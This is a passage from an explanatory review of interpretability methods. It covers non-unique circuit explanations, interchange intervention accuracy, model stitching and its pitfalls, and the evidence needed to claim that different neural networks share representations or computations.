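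As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the second search, and none had only one interpreted circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so it only weakly constrains explanations. Training a network on more logical operations at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, so more varied behaviour may narrow the choice. But the problem also occurs beyond toy tasks. The last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

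Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that allows this, but such an explanation isn't enough to establish that two networks share a mechanism. Two researchers could study identical copies of the XOR network, each find a different valid explanation, and wrongly conclude that the copies work differently. Conversely, if two networks each have thousands of explanations, finding one in common is weak evidence that they work alike.

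### Swapping activations within a network

Interchange interventions test an explanation of how a network works by changing its internal activity. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it first calculates a + b and then adds c. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 7, 5, 6. We then repeat the first run, but replace the activations that we think carry a + b with those from the second run. If the explanation is correct, the network should give 12 + 3 = 15. If those units carry b + c instead, it should give 1 + 11 = 12. Without the swap, both algorithms give 6 and 18, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary outputs.

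Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (swaps with the predicted answer) / (all swaps tested)

Two networks can be compared by testing whether both match the same algorithm. For each network, the test replaces the activations thought to encode one of the algorithm's intermediate results with those from another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This adds causal evidence to output agreement, because it shows whether the network uses the intermediate result. A lookup table with no intermediate result would fail the test.

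A perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since all 159 matches for the XOR network had an IIA of 1. The risk of finding multiple explanations grows with the flexibility of the search, as it did in Avitan and Golan's simulations. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses gradient descent to find combinations of units that match a chosen variable. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether such interventions can activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. That may justify using them, but it doesn't show that two networks compute their answers in the same way.

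### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's hidden layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it as a tool for comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They take the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, keep both fixed, and train only a simple connecting layer between them:

input → early layers of A → connecting layer → later layers of B → output

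If a network that joins A's early layers to B's later layers is about as accurate as B, then B's later layers can use the output of A's early layers. Bansal and colleagues found that good networks with the same architecture could be joined this way with little loss of accuracy, even when one was trained with labels and the other without.

Stitching has an advantage over CKA because the connecting layer can undo differences that don't matter to the later layers. If A's hidden layer is a stretched version of B's, CKA can be close to zero, but a linear connecting layer can reverse the stretch, so the combined network works as well as B. Unlike prediction agreement, which compares only final answers, stitching also tests a particular layer.

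However, a successful stitch doesn't show that the two layers contain the same information. The earlier classifiers of cows and camels each have a single hidden unit, which responds to the animal's shape in one classifier and to the background in the other. If we connect the shape unit to the background classifier's readout, the combined classifier is always right and even outperforms the background classifier.

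*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) reported such cases in trained networks. Its experiments joined models that relied on very different cues, as well as models trained on different tasks and kinds of data. Even random noise could be joined to a network's later layers if it was arranged in clusters, because the connecting layer only had to move each cluster to where the later layers would give the right label. This is easiest near the output, where a network has already separated the classes.

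Comparing the combined network's individual answers with B's, and not only their accuracies, can reveal the problem. In the example, the combined classifier and the background classifier agree on 98% of ordinary images, but on only 50% when backgrounds are assigned at random. Stitching in an untrained network or clustered noise would also be a useful control, since success with either would show that the connecting layer and B's later layers depend little on A.

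### Evidence for universality at each level

Researchers who claim that different networks give the same outputs have to specify the range of inputs. For modular addition, they can test every input. For images or text, they should compare soft predictions and errors, test unfamiliar inputs, and search for inputs on which the networks disagree. They should also compare the level of agreement with that between other networks of equal accuracy.

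To claim that representations are universal, researchers must choose a similarity measure and justify the differences it ignores. The score should clearly exceed the scores for untrained networks and for shuffled inputs. A low score can also mislead, because two networks trained on modular addition may place the inputs around the same kind of circle but in different orders. Researchers should decide whether to ignore such reordering before they compare the networks, and apply the same rule to networks they expect to differ.

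The claim that networks share a universal computation requires the most evidence. It has to state the level of description and name at least one rival algorithm at that level, because a description broad enough to fit any successful network can't be wrong. Interventions should support the proposed algorithm over its rival in every network, with equal freedom to search for a match to each algorithm. The method also needs testing. One could build some networks that add angles and others that average positions, hide which is which, and check whether the method sorts them correctly. If it can't, its results on trained networks are not evidence that they share a mechanism.
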